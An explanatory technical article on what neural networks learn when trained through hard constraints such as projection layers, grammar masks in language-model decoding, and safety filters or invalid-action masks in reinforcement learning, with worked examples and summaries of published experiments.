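# What a neural network learns when it is trained through a hard constraint

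## The constraint, the base network and the test of removing one from the other

A neural network is a function that turns an input (a photograph, a question, the positions of several robots) into an output, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, from examples or by trial and error. Ordinary training makes good outputs likely, but it cannot guarantee that every output will obey a given rule, such as that code has valid syntax or that two drones do not collide. Engineers who need that guarantee can put a fixed component after the network, which turns any output that breaks the rule into one that obeys it. The combined system then always obeys the rule, but it is much less obvious what the network itself has learned after training with the component, and what it would do without it.

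The requirement is the condition every output should meet, and the allowed set contains all the outputs that meet it for a given input. The base network is the trainable part. It produces a raw output, which the constraint layer, which has no weights of its own, turns into a final output inside the allowed set. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) formally states the guarantee that the final output lies in the allowed set for every input and every setting of the weights. Because this includes random weights, a network that has learned nothing still meets the requirement with the layer attached, so the guarantee is no evidence about the base network. In *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on forcing language models to follow a grammar, the guarantees likewise concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

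Researchers call a constraint of this kind hard. A soft constraint is an extra term in the training objective that grows when an output breaks the rule, and the result, as Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, explain, is a compromise between fitting the data and satisfying the rule. (They use "hard" in a slightly different sense. Their training procedure has to satisfy the rule exactly on a set of inputs, and at the end there is no component to take away.)

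Suppose a model reads a household's energy bill and fills in two boxes, the percentage spent on heating and the percentage spent on everything else. The two numbers must add to 100. On one bill the true answer is 60 and 40, but the base network proposes 70 and 40, which adds to 110. One possible constraint layer is a projection, which replaces an output with the nearest point in the allowed set. The nearest pair that adds to 100 is 65 and 35, so the projection subtracts half of the excess from each box. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses a layer of this type to keep predictions about transport networks within known constraints.

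### Training through a fixed layer

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad an output is. With squared errors, the final answer of 65 and 35 has a loss of 25 + 25 = 50. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient: it starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying the slopes of all the steps that led there. When a constraint layer comes last, the product has three factors, which Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, write out for projections:

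(loss per unit of final output) × (final output per unit of raw output) × (raw output per unit of weight)

The middle factor belongs to the constraint layer. Training never alters it, but the whole signal to the base network passes through it.

In the example, the first factor is (10, −10), because raising the first box increases the loss and raising the second decreases it at the same rate. The projection turns a small change (a, b) in the raw pair into a change of ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) in the final pair. It keeps the difference between the two changes and cancels any change common to both boxes. The gradient that reaches the base network is therefore still (10, −10), which has no effect on the sum. Training moves the raw pair from 70 and 40 through 69 and 41 towards 65 and 45, which still add to 110. At that point the projection gives 60 and 40, the loss is zero, and training stops.

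When the same network is trained without the projection, the loss compares the raw pair directly with 60 and 40. The gradient is (20, 0), and the first box falls to 60. The pair now adds to 100 because the correct answers do, even though the training didn't impose that requirement. Unlike this simplified example, a real network uses the same weights for both boxes and for all bills, so a step that should leave the sum unchanged may well change it.

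A language model would write the form as text, one token (a word, a number or a piece of either) at a time. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the model has already written 60 in the first box, and three candidates for the second box, 40, 50 and 30, have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, which is 40, so the loss is about 0.41. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the probability minus 1 for the correct token and the probability for every other token. That gives (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), so a training step raises the logit of 40 and lowers the other two. The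 constraint layer for text is usually a mask, a rule that sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Here it would leave only 40, with a probability of 1.

In reinforcement learning, there is no correct answer to compare the network's output with. The network is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Actions earn rewards, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over time. A safety filter can replace a dangerous action with a safe one before the action is taken. The policy then learns from what happened after the replacement, often without any gradient passing through the filter. Masks, projections, safety filters, fixed rules, penalty losses and distillation (teaching an unconstrained network to copy constrained outputs) differ in the training signal they give the base network, so the arithmetic of the energy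 form does not apply to all of them.

### Transfer, indifference and dependence

Transfer means that the base network, with the constraint removed, meets the requirement more often than a network trained without the constraint. The test compares the two networks' violation rates, the share of raw outputs that fall outside the allowed set. For example, a network trained with the projection shows transfer if it writes a bad sum on 5 percent of new bills after the projection is removed, while a network trained without it does so on 20 percent.

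Dependence means that the base network performs worse without the constraint than a comparable network trained without it. A violation rate of 60 percent, against 20 percent for the comparable network, would count as dependence. So would less accurate output percentages, even if they summed correctly. One network can therefore show transfer in its violation rate and dependence in the quality of its answers, so a claim of either needs to name the measurement.

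Indifference means that the training signal neither rewards nor punishes raw violations, so their rate depends on the random starting weights and on side effects of training. A direct check is to add 10 to both boxes of the raw output and see whether the training loss changes. With the projection, it does not. A less direct sign is a violation rate that varies between training runs while the quality of the final answers stays the same. Indifference alone does not determine how the base network will compare with one trained without the constraint, but where ordinary training would have taught the requirement, dependence is the expected result.

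### Two ways to train and two ways to evaluate

Telling these outcomes apart takes two networks, each evaluated twice.

| | Evaluated without the constraint | Evaluated with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the constraint** | The control: what ordinary training teaches | The late-addition test: what the constraint contributes to a network that never trained with it |
| **Trained with the constraint** | The removal test: what the base network does alone | The complete system in normal use |

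Results from the complete system in normal use reveal the least about the base network, though they are the natural ones to report, because the final outputs meet the requirement whatever happened in training. Recording the raw outputs while the constraint is on is as good as removing it for the energy form, but not for a language model or a robot, because each corrected step determines the situation in which the network takes the next one. For example, a filter that keeps robots apart also keeps the policy out of near-collisions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch, in which the environment responds to the corrected action during training and to the raw action after the filter is removed. The removal test therefore has to let the network run by itself.

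In practice, constraints are often added after training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a model trained to follow a developer's data format, to which the company then added a mask to catch the remaining failures. The worry is that the network has had no chance to adjust to the corrections. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that enforcing constraints after training may give suboptimal results, and Grontas and colleagues give the same reason for training through their projection. In the form example, suppose an unconstrained network proposes 70 and 40, and the 40 is correct. A projection added afterwards changes the 40 to 35. The total squared error falls from 100 to 50, but the second box is now wrong.

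The removal test is hard to interpret without the control, because a network that still obeys the requirement once the constraint is removed may have learned to do so from the data rather than from training with the constraint. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, points out that standard training already teaches language models to suppress the tokens that a program checker would reject. Márquez-Neila and colleagues similarly note that accurate numerical predictions satisfy the constraints implicitly, provided the training examples do.

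The opposite mistake is to read any drop in performance as damage done by training with the constraint. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call an agent dependent on its safety filter if performance falls significantly once the filter is off. This definition is sensible for someone about to switch the filter off, but it compares the agent only with itself. Imagine a network that fills in 90 percent of forms correctly with the constraint and 70 percent without it, while a control trained without the constraint manages 85 and 60. The first network loses 20 points when the constraint is removed but still scores 10 points higher than the control, so training with the constraint did it no harm.

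To be comparable, as the definition of dependence requires, the control should have the same architecture, data, starting situations and amount of training, and its settings should be chosen with the same care. Hamilton and colleagues complain that comparisons in safe reinforcement learning often fail to meet this standard, for instance by giving only the safe method an easier range of starting conditions or a round of tuning. They train every combination from ten random seeds, because a single run can go well or badly by luck. The choice of control also matters, because a network trained with a penalty for violations sets a higher standard than one trained on the task alone. A method that beats the task-only control may not beat the one trained with a penalty.

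### Task score, violation rate and size of the correction

Three measurements are easy to run together. The task score measures how good the answer is. The violation rate counts how often the raw output breaks the requirement, and the size of the correction is the distance between the raw output and the final one. Here are three raw outputs for the bill whose true answer is 60 and 40:

| Raw output | Meets the requirement? | Correction | Final output | Final error |
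|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 70 | Yes | None | 30, 70 | 30 points in each box |
| 61, 41 | No | 1 point from each box | 60, 40 | None |
| 80, 60 | No | 20 points from each box | 60, 40 | None |

A network that always behaved as in the last row would score perfectly on the task with the constraint on and be useless with it off. We cannot distinguish this network from the harmless case in the row above by its violation rate. In the first row, the output has a valid form but wrong contents, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its mask.

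For text, a natural measure of the correction's size is the probability that the mask removes. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the complement, Z, which is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. The mask divides the probability of each allowed token by Z. In the form, Z was 0.67, so the mask removed 0.33. The paper also reports accuracy separately from the parse rate, the share of outputs that a program can read.

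Similar names can refer to different measures in different papers. Grontas and colleagues report a "constraint violation" that measures the largest amount by which any condition fails, not how often conditions fail. A violation rate for numerical outputs also requires a tolerance, since two decimal numbers from a network will almost never add to exactly 100.

### When the answer matters

The simplest reason to care whether the network works without its constraint is speed. Gadipudi and colleagues report that, for a team of 20 robots, their joint safety filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while the policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The filter also needs the position and intended action of every robot in one place, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but may be impossible in the field.

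Sometimes no constraint is available for a requirement, either. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature that makes its Claude models follow a developer's data format, lists numerical conditions such as a minimum or a maximum among the things the feature does not support. The feature can ensure that the energy form has two boxes with numbers in them, but it relies on the model to make them add to 100. A new format also causes a delay on first use, and the service stops preparing a format after 180 seconds. Anthropic advises developers who run into the limits to keep strict enforcement for the tools where errors cause real problems and to rely on the model's "natural adherence" for simpler ones, which works only as well as the base network has learned to follow the format.

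The constraint may also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the prompt and the preceding reasoning held fixed, a mask cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the allowed set contains that answer. If the set excludes it, the chance is zero. This is a real possibility when requirements are complicated or when software writes them. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), where language models translate requirements into logical formulas, one formula admitted only 2 percent of the outputs that the true rule allows, and so excluded most of the answers in the training data. Anyone who discovers such an error will want to remove the constraint, which leaves only what the base network learned while being trained through it.

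None of this matters much if the constraint always stays on. Dependence on it may then be useful, since the network need not use capacity for what the constraint layer already does. Kim proposes training language models on the assumption that the constraint stays on. For safety filters, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a policy trained without regard to safety can, with the filter in place, match the long-run performance of one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. A removal test on such a policy would measure its behaviour in a situation its designers never intend to occur.

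## Language models trained with invalid tokens masked

Constrained decoding adds a check each time a language model picks a token. A parser or similar program finds the tokens that could follow the text so far and still allow a valid ending. A mask removes all other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity before the softmax. The model picks one of the remaining tokens, and the parser updates its record of the text before the next check. In Kim's example, the code begins `int x = 10; int r =`. The next name has to be an existing variable, so the check allows x and rejects y and z.

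The check has to work on tokens, which may be smaller than the units the rule refers to. Suppose the only names in use are x1 and x2, and the model writes each as two tokens, such as x and 1 for x1. The mask then allows only x at the first step and only 1 or 2 at the second.

A token passes the check if at least one valid ending exists, even if the model gives that ending a tiny probability. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when a model turns English sentences into glosses, the capitalised labels that stand for signs in a sign language. On one sentence, an off-the-shelf Llama model that had not been trained with the mask gave the first token THE a probability of 0.82. The grammar then accepted only glosses beginning with those letters, so the model had to write THEREFORE-DESC, using tokens to which it gave almost no probability. An obvious remedy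 is to use the mask during training as well, so that the model learns to choose among the tokens the mask allows.

### The same mask inside the training loss

During training the correct text is known, so the parser can read it up to any position and list the tokens allowed next. The mask then rescales the probabilities of those tokens before the cross-entropy is computed. Let S be the set of allowed tokens, y the correct token, and p(S) the total probability of the allowed tokens, which Nguyen and colleagues call Z. After masking, the correct token has probability p(y)/p(S), and the masked loss is -log(p(y)/p(S)). The rule must never exclude the correct token, because the loss would then be infinite.

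Kim derives the relation between this loss and the ordinary one by writing the probability of the correct token as a product:

p(y) = p(S) × [p(y)/p(S)]

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log p(y) = −log p(S) − log [p(y)/p(S)]

The ordinary cross-entropy is the sum of the support loss, −log p(S), and the masked loss. Here S is the set of allowed tokens, so the support loss is zero only if the model puts all its probability on them. Training with the mask minimizes only the masked loss.

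Kim's worked example has three tokens, x, y and z, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The correct token is x, and the rule disallows z. The cross-entropy is −log 0.3 = 1.204. The mask removes z and leaves x and y with 0.5 each, so the masked loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. The two allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.6 before masking, so the support loss is −log 0.6 = 0.511. The masked loss and the support loss add up to the cross-entropy. If the probability of z falls to 0.1 and x and y rise to 0.45 each, the cross-entropy drops to 0.799, but the masked loss stays at 0.693 because the ratio of x to y has not changed.

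The gradient splits in the same way. Each entry below is the slope of a loss with respect to one logit, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction.

| | x (correct) | y (allowed) | z (disallowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Support loss | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Masked loss | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The support loss moves probability from z to both allowed tokens, and the masked loss moves it from y to x. For any disallowed token, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the token's logit equals the token's probability, and all of that slope comes from the support loss. Training with the mask therefore removes the only term that lowers the logits of disallowed tokens. Adding any number to the logit of z leaves the masked loss unchanged, so the gradient for that logit is zero. Game-playing agents trained with masked actions receive the same zero gradient.

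In the energy form, the mask leaves 40 as the only possible second number, so the masked loss is zero from the start and the network learns nothing from that position. The ordinary gradient there, (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), comes entirely from the support loss.

A disallowed token can still gain or lose probability as a side effect of training. Suppose the probabilities of x, y and z before masking are 0.12, 0.48 and 0.4, with x correct and z disallowed as before. After masking, x has 0.2 and y has 0.8, so the masked gradient is (−0.8, 0.8, 0). A step of a tenth of that size raises the logit of x by 0.08 and lowers that of y by the same amount. Because y started with more probability than x, its exponentiated logit falls by more than that of x rises, and the share of z increases from 40 percent to about 41. If x starts with 0.48 and y with 0.12, a step of a tenth of the new gradient lowers the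 share of z slightly. In a real network, the step also changes weights that affect the logit of z at other positions, in directions unrelated to the rule.

Kim notes that the support loss could have a weight, with zero giving masked training and one giving ordinary training; a program with several checks, such as for grammar, variable names and types, could give each check its own weight. Kim's experiments cover only the case where all the weights are zero. Semantic loss applies the idea of a support loss to logical formulas.

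### The case for leaving the rule outside the model

*Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (Papay, Klinger and Padó, 2021) studies whether to impose a rule during training or only at decoding. It does so for conditional random fields, models that assign a probability to a whole sequence of labels, for instance to mark which words in a sentence form a name. In that task, a label for "inside a name" cannot follow a label for "outside". The constrained model divides the probability of each valid sequence by the total probability of all valid sequences, so it masks whole sequences, whereas a language model's mask works token by token. Kim's identity still holds if p(S) is replaced by the probability of the whole set of valid sequences.

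Papay and colleagues prove that constrained training is never worse than adding the constraint at decoding, as measured by the likelihood of the data under the constrained model. Both methods use the constrained model at decoding, but constrained training chooses weights to maximize this likelihood, so weights from unconstrained training can at most match it. The result assumes each method finds its optimal weights and compares the methods only with the constraint applied, so it doesn't show how the weights would behave without it.

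Kim argues that masked training should be easier for a small model with limited capacity, because it has many acceptable answers to reach instead of one. If x is the only valid token, ordinary training has to bring the probabilities to (1, 0, 0). With the mask, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) are just as good, since both become (1, 0, 0) after masking.

Kim makes this precise for the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Suppose there are five variable names, any two of which may be in use, and the list holds only one number, h. If the names have logits 0, h, 2h, 3h and 4h, then with the mask, some value of h gives any desired ratio between the probabilities of the two names in use. Without the mask, the model can only rank the five names in order, in reverse order or all equal, so it can't put the second and fourth above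 the other three. Kim proves that when any m names from a large enough pool may be allowed together, a width of m − 1 is enough for a masked model, whereas an ordinary model needs 2m.

To test this, Kim trained small four-layer models on an artificial language with 61 variable names. Each statement lists 12 names as in use, followed by a function that makes some names more likely than others. The model has to predict the next name. The theory predicts a minimum width of 11 with the mask and 24 without it. Kim measured the excess loss, which is the loss minus the lowest value any model could reach. For the masked models, it fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11 and stayed there at larger widths. For the unmasked models, it was above 0.8 at every tested width below 24 and still 0.18 at width 32.

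A second experiment varied the number of layers. Each prompt contains an arithmetic formula, and the remainder when its value is divided by 5 determines which of five groups of four names is allowed. A separate tag determines which names within the group are more likely, with the same proportions in every group. With the mask, the model only has to learn the tags, and two layers were enough. Without the mask, the model also has to evaluate formulas with up to 24 operators, and its loss halved when the number of layers increased from two to eight. The third experiment used the 61 names again and varied the amount of training data.

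Kim also evaluated the ordinary models with the mask added afterwards, which is the late-addition test.

| Excess loss | Trained and evaluated with the mask | Mask added after ordinary training | Ordinary training, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 0.0005 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Two layers | 0.00003 | 0.0016 | 1.10 |
| Eight layers | 0.00003 | 0.0016 | 0.53 |
| 2.4 million training pairs | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
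| 36 million training pairs | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

The middle column is the fair comparison for anyone who plans to keep the mask, because both models use it there. The model trained with the mask does better in every row, by a factor of more than fifty. It also does better with 2.4 million training pairs than the ordinary model does with 36 million. Having to learn the rule seems to make the ordinary model less accurate at choosing among the tokens the rule allows.

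A control experiment supports this reading. When the same 12 names were in use throughout, so that there was hardly any rule to learn, the two kinds of model had almost equal excess losses (0.00020 and 0.00023). Differences in settings don't fully explain the gap either. In the data experiment, Kim tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, and the masked model still had the lower loss in all eight comparisons. Kim did not do this tuning for the formula task.

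Still, these are very small models, and the tasks favor the argument because the rule is hard to learn and doesn't help predict which allowed name comes next. In real code, a network that tracks which variables exist probably also has more information about which one the programmer wants next, so learning the rule might help it choose. Kim presents the experiments as a preliminary test, and they don't show how much of the gain would remain in a large model trained on real programs.

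### What the masked model knows about the rule

The formula experiment is the only one that directly measured a masked model's raw probabilities. For each prompt, Kim added up the unmasked probability of each of the five groups and checked whether the allowed group had the largest total. In the masked models it did about one time in five, which is chance, even for the shortest formulas. Ordinary models with two layers were right at least 95 percent of the time on formulas with up to three or four operators. Those with four layers reached that accuracy on formulas with up to five operators, and those with eight layers on formulas with up to seven or eight.

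This is dependence as defined here. The mask kept the network from learning something it would have learned without the mask from the same data in the same training time. If the mask were removed, the model trained with it would guess on short formulas, where the ordinary model is almost always right. On the longest formulas, removing the mask would make little difference, since the network had not learned the rule through ordinary training either. How much the network fails to learn because of the mask therefore depends on how much of the rule it could have learned from the data.

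The check is not a full removal test, because Kim does not report the masked models' loss without the mask or count their violations when they write without it. A model that spread its probability evenly over the five groups would break the rule in four out of five answers, but accuracy at picking the largest group does not determine how evenly the probability is spread. The models also started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge of the rule.

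A pretrained language model does have such knowledge. It was trained on a great deal of code and formatted text, and it gives little probability to many invalid tokens even without a mask. The masked loss does not directly push the model towards or away from invalid tokens, so fine-tuning through a mask might leave much of this knowledge intact, or weaken it through side effects. Settling this would take a removal test on a fine-tuned model, and neither of the two fine-tuning studies that Kim names as forerunners includes one.

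### Fine-tuning with the mask

*Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend games, films or toys, all of which must exist in the shop's catalogue. The mask is built from a tree of all the titles in the catalogue. After the first few tokens of a title, it allows only tokens that continue some real title. The mask applies only inside titles, not to the rest of the model's reply.

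Liao and colleagues' comparison is nearly a complete test. After ordinary fine-tuning and without a mask, 1.8 percent of recommended games, 17 percent of films and 36 percent of toys were not in the catalogue. Adding the mask at decoding reduced all three figures to zero. They then trained with the masked loss and kept the mask at decoding, which isolates the effect of masking in training. The table gives the percentage of users whose actual next choice was among the ten recommendations.

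| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary loss, mask added at decoding | Masked loss, mask kept at decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Games | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| Films | Films | 14.00 | 14.43 |
| Toys | Toys | 5.81 | 6.05 |
| Toys | Films | 7.43 | 9.53 |
| Films | Toys | 5.03 | 5.72 |

The masked loss makes almost no difference on the catalogue used in training. It helps much more when the model recommends from a different catalogue, with gains of 28 percent in one direction and 14 percent in the other. When the training data also includes ordinary conversation, these gains are 57 and 10 percent.

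Liao and colleagues attribute the gains to the match between training and decoding, but the loss identity suggests a more specific reason. When a model is trained on toys, the support loss lowers the probability of every token that does not continue a toy title. Some of these tokens begin film titles, so ordinary training partly unlearns what the model will need for the new film catalogue. The masked loss does not have this effect. If that is right, leaving invalid tokens untrained is an advantage whenever the requirement may change later, provided that a mask for the new requirement is available.

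In this comparison, Liao and colleagues do not include a model trained with the masked loss but run without the mask. The ordinary model often named films and toys that were not in the catalogue, so training with the masked loss could have made such errors much more or less common.

Their system also shows that a mask's guarantee can depend partly on what the network has learned, because the mask switches on only after the model writes a marker that opens a title. When Liao and colleagues prompted a Llama model to use the marker without fine-tuning it, the model often wrote the wrong number of markers, and 12 percent of its film recommendations came from outside the catalogue despite the mask. After fine-tuning, it wrote the right number of markers when asked for recommendations, and it put a marker where none belonged in only about 1 percent or fewer of its replies to maths questions.

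*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains but gives weaker evidence for the masked loss. Its system, GraFT, translates instructions for robots into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order. For example, "go to the red room, then push a box into the green one" becomes a formula with two events, the second after the first. One model, BERT, replaces the phrases for objects and actions with numbered placeholders, and then a second, T5, writes the formula. At each step, the grammar of temporal logic allows between 1 and 20 of T5's roughly 32,000 tokens. GraFT masks the rest both in the training loss and at decoding.

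With 2,000 training examples drawn from all three of the paper's datasets, GraFT translated an average of 99.6 percent of new instructions correctly, compared with about 94 percent for NL2TL, the best earlier system. With 500 examples, the figures were 91 and 86 percent. To test GraFT on unfamiliar material, the researchers trained it on two datasets at a time and evaluated it on all three. They report an average "out-of-domain" gain of 14 points, but this average includes the two datasets used for training. In the three tests, accuracy on the left-out dataset rose from 60 to 63 percent, from 23 to 41 percent, and from 15 to 21 percent, an average gain of 9 points. Most of GraFT's translations on the left-out datasets were therefore wrong, although all the formulas were grammatical.

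It is impossible to tell how much of this gain is due to the masked loss, because NL2TL uses a different model for the placeholders and decodes without a grammar. The evaluation lacks the comparison that Liao and colleagues made, between ordinary and masked training with the mask on at decoding in both cases, so the gain could come from the better placeholders or from constrained decoding.

English and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for the gain, but these are flawed. They cite as an advantage that the masked loss is never higher than the ordinary one, but this is true of any model, trained or not, because the masked loss leaves out a term that cannot be negative. They also argue that masking shrinks the gradient of every logit and so makes training less noisy. In Kim's example, however, masking raises the gradient for y from 0.3 to 0.5. Masking can also increase the length of the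 whole gradient. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, and the first is correct and the third disallowed, the length rises from 1.16 to 1.27. Kim's capacity argument better explains why masked training might help.

### Reinforcement learning under a mask

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it has written itself, so a method can apply the mask when sampling the text, when updating the weights, or both.

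*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mask in both places. This one has nothing to do with validity. When language models generate text, they often sample only from the most probable tokens, for example from the smallest set that together has 90 percent of the probability, which keeps very unlikely tokens out of the text. DeepSeek does this during reinforcement learning too. (A 2022 paper, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, describes an earlier method of the same family, which takes the set of likely tokens from a periodically refreshed copy of the model.)

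The model writes a large batch of answers, then training makes several updates from it. Each update needs the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler cuts the last. It then picks the first with a probability of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If the update uses the full probabilities, the ratio is 0.6/0.67 = 0.9, even though the weights have not changed. Such errors destabilise training. DeepSeek's solution, called "Keep Sampling Mask", stores the mask from the sampling step and applies it again in the update, which brings the ratio in this example back to 1. DeepSeek reports that cutting tokens and reusing the mask preserves language consistency during training, but gives no figures.

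A token that the sampler cuts gets no gradient from the reward at that position, by the same algebra as in Kim's loss. This does little harm here because the set of allowed tokens depends on the model's own probabilities, so the masked tokens were already unlikely. A grammar, by contrast, may forbid the model's most likely token. This case shows that developers deliberately train large models through a mask for stability, but it isn't evidence about whether a model learns a rule imposed from outside.

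GrammarRL applies the grammar mask when the model generates outputs, but its training update uses the probabilities from before masking. For each input, the model writes four candidate outputs under the mask. Three are sampled, and the fourth comes from beam search, which develops several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. With no correct answers to compare against, a frozen copy of the original model scores each candidate by how probable the output is given the input and by how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. A candidate's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other three. Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

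That last choice brings the support loss back. The unmasked loss for a candidate is its masked loss plus its support loss, and the update multiplies both by the advantage. When a candidate has a positive advantage, the update lowers the probability of the invalid tokens at each of its positions, as ordinary training would. On this reasoning, GrammarRL should produce some transfer, while a masked update should produce none.

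Bad candidates weaken this prediction because they have the opposite effect on invalid tokens. In the earlier example, x, y and z have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and z is invalid. If one candidate continues with x and has an advantage of 1, while another continues with y and has an advantage of −1, their gradients are (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.7, −0.4). These add to (−1, 1, 0), so the effect on z cancels. The four advantages always add to zero, so the effect on invalid tokens cancels wherever all four candidates share the same text so far, including at the first token. Invalid tokens become less likely along the good candidates and more likely along the bad ones only after the candidates diverge.

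Two other parts of the method have opposing effects. The first score measures probability without the mask, so it favours candidates that pass through positions where the original model already preferred valid tokens. But a small penalty for drifting from the original model slightly lowers the probability of every sampled candidate, all of which are valid. Any transfer should be uneven, and strongest on the kind of text that the trained model now tends to write.

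Tuccio and colleagues did not test this. They kept the grammar on throughout training and evaluation, which suits their purpose of getting better answers from a model that will always use its grammar. They decided against rewarding valid outputs over invalid ones because they thought the signal was weak when most samples are invalid. Their baseline is the original model with the mask added at decoding. GrammarRL improved on it by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model. The largest gain was in the translation into glosses, where the smallest model went from 34 to 57 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Beam search raised the original model's score from 34 to 39 but lowered the trained model's from 57 to 54.

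Tuccio and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have learned to prefer beginnings that lead to good endings, so that it no longer needs the search. That would be a change in the base network and would explain how the model avoids traps such as THEREFORE-DESC. But a model can learn to choose better among valid tokens without making invalid ones any less likely, and with the grammar on, the scores would be the same whether or not invalid tokens had become less likely.

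## Game and planning agents trained with invalid actions masked

Researchers have trained game-playing agents with a mask and then had them play without it, which provides evidence that is missing for language models. An agent in a game chooses from a fixed list of actions, most of which are usually impossible at any moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the number of actions in the strategy game Dota 2 as 1,837,080. An impossible action might be buying an item without enough gold. Developers usually mask such actions the way a grammar masks invalid tokens.

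### The gradient on a masked action

Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions, each with a logit of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Policy gradient methods, which are used to train most of these agents, then move the logits in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Without a mask, that direction is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the logits of the other three actions fall even though the agent has tried none of them.

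Now suppose the third action is invalid. The mask leaves the other three with a probability of 0.33 each, and the direction becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The reward only multiplies this list, so no reward can move the third logit. The masked loss likewise gives a disallowed token's logit a gradient of zero. Huang and Ontañón also prove that the masked direction is the correct policy gradient for the agent with its mask on, because in each situation the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. The mask therefore does not distort the training of the complete system, but it gives the base network no direct information about the rule.

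As with tokens, the third action's unmasked probability can still change as a side effect. It falls from 25 to 23 percent after one full step in the masked direction, because the first logit has risen.

### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón ran their removal test in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. A worker must carry resources from a mine to a base, and earns 1 point for each pick-up and each delivery. A game lasts at most 200 steps. Each order specifies a unit's square on the map and what the unit should do. Usually only the worker and the base can take orders, so a random square is valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The mask removed the invalid squares. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

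In the table, an invalid order is one given to an empty square, a busy unit or an opponent's unit. The control agent was trained without a mask or a penalty.

| Map | Return with the mask | Return after removal | Invalid orders per game after removal | Return of the control | Invalid orders per game, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 | 30.3 | 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 | 0.3 | 193 |
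| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 | 1.0 | 187 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 | 0.5 | 199 |

Without the mask, these networks lose a good deal of return but still beat the control on every map, so by that measure they do not depend on it. On the three larger maps they also give fewer invalid orders than the control, which counts as transfer. However, the control is a very weak baseline there because it never learned to harvest, and an unmasked agent with enough training to master the task might do far better. The smallest map is the only one where both agents learned the game. There, the network trained with the mask gave 81 invalid orders per game and the control gave 5, so the mask did keep the network from learning the rule on that map.

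Huang and Ontañón also tried penalizing the agent for each invalid action. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 produced the full return of 40 with almost no invalid actions, a better result than the network trained with a mask achieved once its mask was removed. On the larger maps, no penalty brought the return above 1. Most of the penalized agents there took almost no invalid actions, so they had learned the rule but very little else. A penalty of 1 led to a return of zero even on the smallest map, probably because it discouraged the agent from exploring.

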